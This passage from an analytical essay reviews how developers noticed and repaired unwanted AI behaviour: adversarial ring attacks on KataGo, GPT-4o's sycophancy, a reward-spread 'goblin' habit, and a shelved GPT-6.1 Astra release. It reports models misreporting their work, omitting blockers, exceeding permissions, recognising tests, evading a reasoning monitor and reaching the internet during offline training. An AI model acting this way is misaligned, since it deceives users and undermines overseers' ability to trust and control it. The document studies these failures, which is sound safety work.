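A list from outside the learner can expose such gaps. In *CasePlay* (2026), a model writes medical questions from case reports. The researchers extract detailed clues from each report and measure the share that the questions cover. If a report contains twenty clues and the questions use twelve, coverage is 60%, and the developer can see which eight are missing. For errands, real user requests could serve as the outside list.

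The categories still have to capture the difference that matters. Difficulty is not enough. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills. Measures of surface diversity missed the collapse of R-Zero's curriculum. Counting errands by subject would, like Prism's map, miss conflicts between finishing an errand and respecting the user's wishes. The developer would need a label for those conflicts, whatever the subject.

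Rarity is again a problem when that label is applied to a large log. Suppose 10 of 10,000 errands contain a conflict, and a language model flags all ten but also mistakenly flags 1% of the others. It flags about 110 errands. If the conflicts then disappear from the next 10,000, it flags about 100, and chance alone could explain the difference. Someone would have to read the flagged errands to notice that the real conflicts had gone. That is manageable, unlike reading all 10,000, which usually isn't.

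Using the log, like writing targeted tests, requires someone to think of the category. But a developer who keeps the log can label the old tasks when a new concern arises and find out when a kind of situation disappeared. The developer still wouldn't know what the learner now pursues, but would know which targeted tests to write.

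## How developers noticed unwanted changes and how far they repaired them

Developers have already had to correct unwanted behaviour in systems that people were using or were about to use. Four cases are well documented publicly, one involving a program that plays the board game Go and three involving OpenAI language models. None matches the errand assistant exactly. The Go program generated its own practice, but its problem was a missing skill. The language models began treating users differently, but OpenAI's explanations do not involve tasks the models chose for themselves.

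### A Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and can capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its own moves determined which positions it practised, so kinds of position it never steered towards could be almost absent from its training. This makes KataGo the closest of the four cases to a self-directed learner.

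By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and many professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for positions that KataGo's self-play had missed. They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

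Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, a new adversary found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo chooses moves by examining possible continuations, and examining more of them makes it stronger. The table shows how often the new adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule.

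| Continuations KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching more continuations before each move reduced KataGo's weakness but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 continuations. At ten million, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home equipment. The adversary that exploited the weakness was poor at Go in general and lost to amateurs.

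The problem did not show up in KataGo's scores or its own predictions. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in three years of people playing against KataGo.

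The KataGo case shows that self-play can leave out a kind of situation even as performance rises far above human level, and that people outside the project may have to search deliberately for the gap. This is not a change in values, since nothing suggests that KataGo had any goal other than winning.

### A repair that kept failing

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo from May 2023. A small share of the right levels also had a large effect in CoinRun.

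But the repair protected KataGo against little more than the attack it was built for. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games with KataGo examining 4,096 continuations per move. The adversary still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried stronger defences of their own. In one defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving for nine rounds, and 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the latest adversary. New adversaries beat every defence.

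| Defence | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Continuations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own repair, December 2023 | KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo's own repair, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo's own repair, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |

The attack in the last row used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The defender had learned to beat the adversaries it met in training, usually more than 95% of the time, but this did not prepare it for new ones. People find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against.

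Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. This ruled out the network design as the cause, and they name self-play as a likely remaining one. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups of stones that happens to fail for rings.

The pressure to keep KataGo strong in normal games may have limited the repair. Its developers kept the share of special positions small, at most a few tenths of a percent, to preserve that strength. Tseng and colleagues write that they were more willing to sacrifice some of it, but their attempt failed even with a much larger share of special positions. Caution about normal play therefore cannot fully explain why the repair was limited.

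The defences did achieve something. Adversaries needed more computing for each win against the repaired program, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks too expensive to be practical. For the errand assistant, the worrying possibility is that practice with privacy conflicts at bakeries would fix its conduct at bakeries and leave its conduct at garages as it was. (This is an analogy. A language model may generalise better from such examples than KataGo did from rings.)

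### Flattery that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. This behaviour is known as *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval.

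OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

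That can happen without anyone removing the reward for honesty. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

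Before the release, the updated model generally did well on OpenAI's sets of prepared questions, including those about its behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

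OpenAI released the model on the strength of good metrics despite a few people's unease, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

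OpenAI restored the old version and said it would add a sycophancy test to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when its metrics looked good. The rollback reversed the sudden change but did not end sycophancy in language models. In 2026, Canale found that larger models in one family agreed with their users more often than smaller ones did.

GPT-4o is not much like a self-directed learner, because its problem came from the reward and not from tasks dropping out of its training. It is closer to the dispute about values than KataGo is, because the model won people's approval at the expense of their interests. On the values view, a bad change can happen without lowering any measured result. Here the measured results supported the change, since users' ratings helped cause the flattery and their reactions in the trial helped get it approved.

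The commercial argument still has some support, because users also helped expose the fault within days. But users can see flattery in every conversation, unlike a phone number that is quietly passed on.

### Goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no test result collapsed and no training measure jumped. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. The word "goblin" had become 2.75 times as common in ChatGPT since the launch of GPT-5.1, but this did not seem alarming, and the cause remained unknown.

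Staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as all other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without goblins or gremlins. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had the unintended effect of giving higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the sets of tasks examined.

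OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI describes a loop that could have carried it further:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in later training.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate.
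5. The model becomes still more inclined to mention goblins.

A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

In March 2026, about four months after its first count, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

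Employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which suppresses the words but leaves the trained habit in place. OpenAI also published the commands for switching the instruction off.

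A preference for goblins is a quirk of style and weak evidence of what a model pursues. The way it spread is more relevant, because one stage's outputs became training material for the next, as in a self-play loop. This can strengthen whatever the earlier stage favoured. But training added the goblin habit, and people chose to reuse those outputs, so the case does not show what happens when a learner drops situations from its own curriculum.

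The increase in goblins was also unusually easy to investigate, because the word is rare enough for an increase to stand out and a computer can count it. If the errand assistant gradually stopped asking its users for permission, there would be no such word to search for. Even in the goblin case, the company counted the word in November but did not trace the source of the increase until after it released GPT-5.4.

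### A release that failed its alignment tests

GPT-6.1 Astra behaved most like the errand assistant. OpenAI had designed it to carry out complex tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

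When OpenAI released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, early that September, it said that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol had. An improvement in one version therefore did not guarantee that the next version would keep it.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible reason for the decline. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority.

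The cake errand presents the same choice. An assistant that gives up easily will stop when the bakery demands a phone number. If training rewards it for overcoming obstacles, it may come to treat the user's instruction as another obstacle. A developer who scored only finished errands would see the more persistent assistant as an improvement. The reports don't reveal how OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra or whether the model chose any of its tasks. The case is therefore evidence about the conflict between persisting with a task and staying within what the user permitted, and only indirect evidence about self-chosen curricula.

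OpenAI found the fault in testing before any customer could encounter it, and cancelled a planned launch as a result. Fifty days later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition between the two companies for business customers at the time.

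The repair was incomplete. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve carrying out tasks, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception". The shelved model had also failed to report its actions accurately to users, so at least one fault of that general kind remained in the released version.

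The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Both results make the good scores harder to trust. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, a new version may score the same as the old one but behave worse with real users. thezvi concludes that similar scores from a newer model mean developers are losing ground. The results don't establish that, but they leave open whether OpenAI fully restored the earlier behaviour.

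Developers can correct a problem quickly when they have a definite rule to check, as an incident in the same month shows. A rule against going online is much easier to monitor than a rule against doing anything the user would mind. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training for its most capable systems and, Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

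### What prompted each correction

| Case | What the usual measures showed | What prompted the correction | When | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's rings | Superhuman play | Outside researchers | About three years after KataGo's publication | Known attacks blocked, new ones still winning in 2024 |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Good test results, and trial users who liked it | User feedback and internal monitoring | Two days after full release | Earlier version restored |
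| Goblins | No failed test | Users and employees | About four months from the first count to the withdrawal of Nerdy | Reward removed, habit still present in GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More persistence on difficult tasks | Dedicated alignment tests | Before release | Replacement similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, worse at reporting obstacles |

No correction in the table began with a fall in measured performance, so capability pressure in the strict sense did not prompt any of them. It worked against correcting GPT-4o, and it would have favoured releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the extent that persistence raises scores.

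Scores may reveal unwanted changes more often than the published cases suggest. When a benchmark drops during training, engineers usually fix the cause, and few companies would publish an essay about it. The cases that attract attention tend to be those that the usual measures missed. Scores did prompt a repair of R-Zero's decline, but the loss there was in mathematics.

Defenders of the capability view can also define pressure more broadly to include commercial incentives. OpenAI wants customers to trust its agents with valuable work, and a model that exceeds its authority or misreports what it did is a poor product, so the company plausibly ran alignment tests on GPT-6.1 Astra partly for commercial reasons. But this incentive could have an effect only because somebody had decided to test for those faults. The sycophancy episode illustrates this, because the company had the same customers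 then but no such test.

OpenAI may have learned from that episode. In May 2025 it promised to let behaviour problems block a release, and sixteen months later it held back a model for exceeding its permissions and misreporting its actions. No source says the promise caused the decision, but the sequence is what one would expect if developers respond to each embarrassment by building better checks for the kinds of failure that have already happened.

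### Whether developers act on what they find

Developers often make good progress on a fault once they have identified it. KataGo stopped losing to the original ring attack after a tiny change to its practice games. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward and removed that reward. Liu, Fu and Ho protected refusals during self-training with almost no loss of capability.

A company that finds a fault can still continue development, and competition can weaken a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

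That revision concerns severe risks from powerful models and does not directly address whether Anthropic would repair a change in a model's values. It matters here because some repairs take time. A company can remove a faulty reward without falling far behind. It would have the same reason to repair a model that had acquired the wrong goal over a long period of self-training, but it might have to discard months of work while its competitors continued.

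OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, because the company gave up a launch even though it was competing just as hard. But the delay lasted only seven weeks, and the replacement had a reporting fault of its own. The decision does not show what OpenAI would do about a fault that took a year to fix.

### Changes that nobody noticed

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often developers notice unwanted changes.

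Suppose that language models undergo 100 unwanted changes, 40 of them conspicuous and 60 subtle. If people notice 90% of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the subtle ones, they will know of 36 conspicuous changes and 3 subtle ones. Anyone who studied those 39 cases would conclude that unwanted changes are usually easy to see, and that people always find them in the end. The other 61 would still be there. (The numbers are invented, and the real proportions could be much better or much worse.)

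The known cases fit this pattern to some extent. Flattery and goblins both appeared openly in the model's answers. The ring weakness was subtle, and researchers found it only because they trained an adversary to look for it, using about a seventh of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. They could also measure the adversary's success by whether it won. They would have had no such clear measure if they had been testing whether KataGo respected somebody's wishes less than it should.

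Researchers can get around this problem by planting faults themselves, so they know how many there are, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for their audits. Even then, an investigator limited to ordinary chat failed in most attempts.
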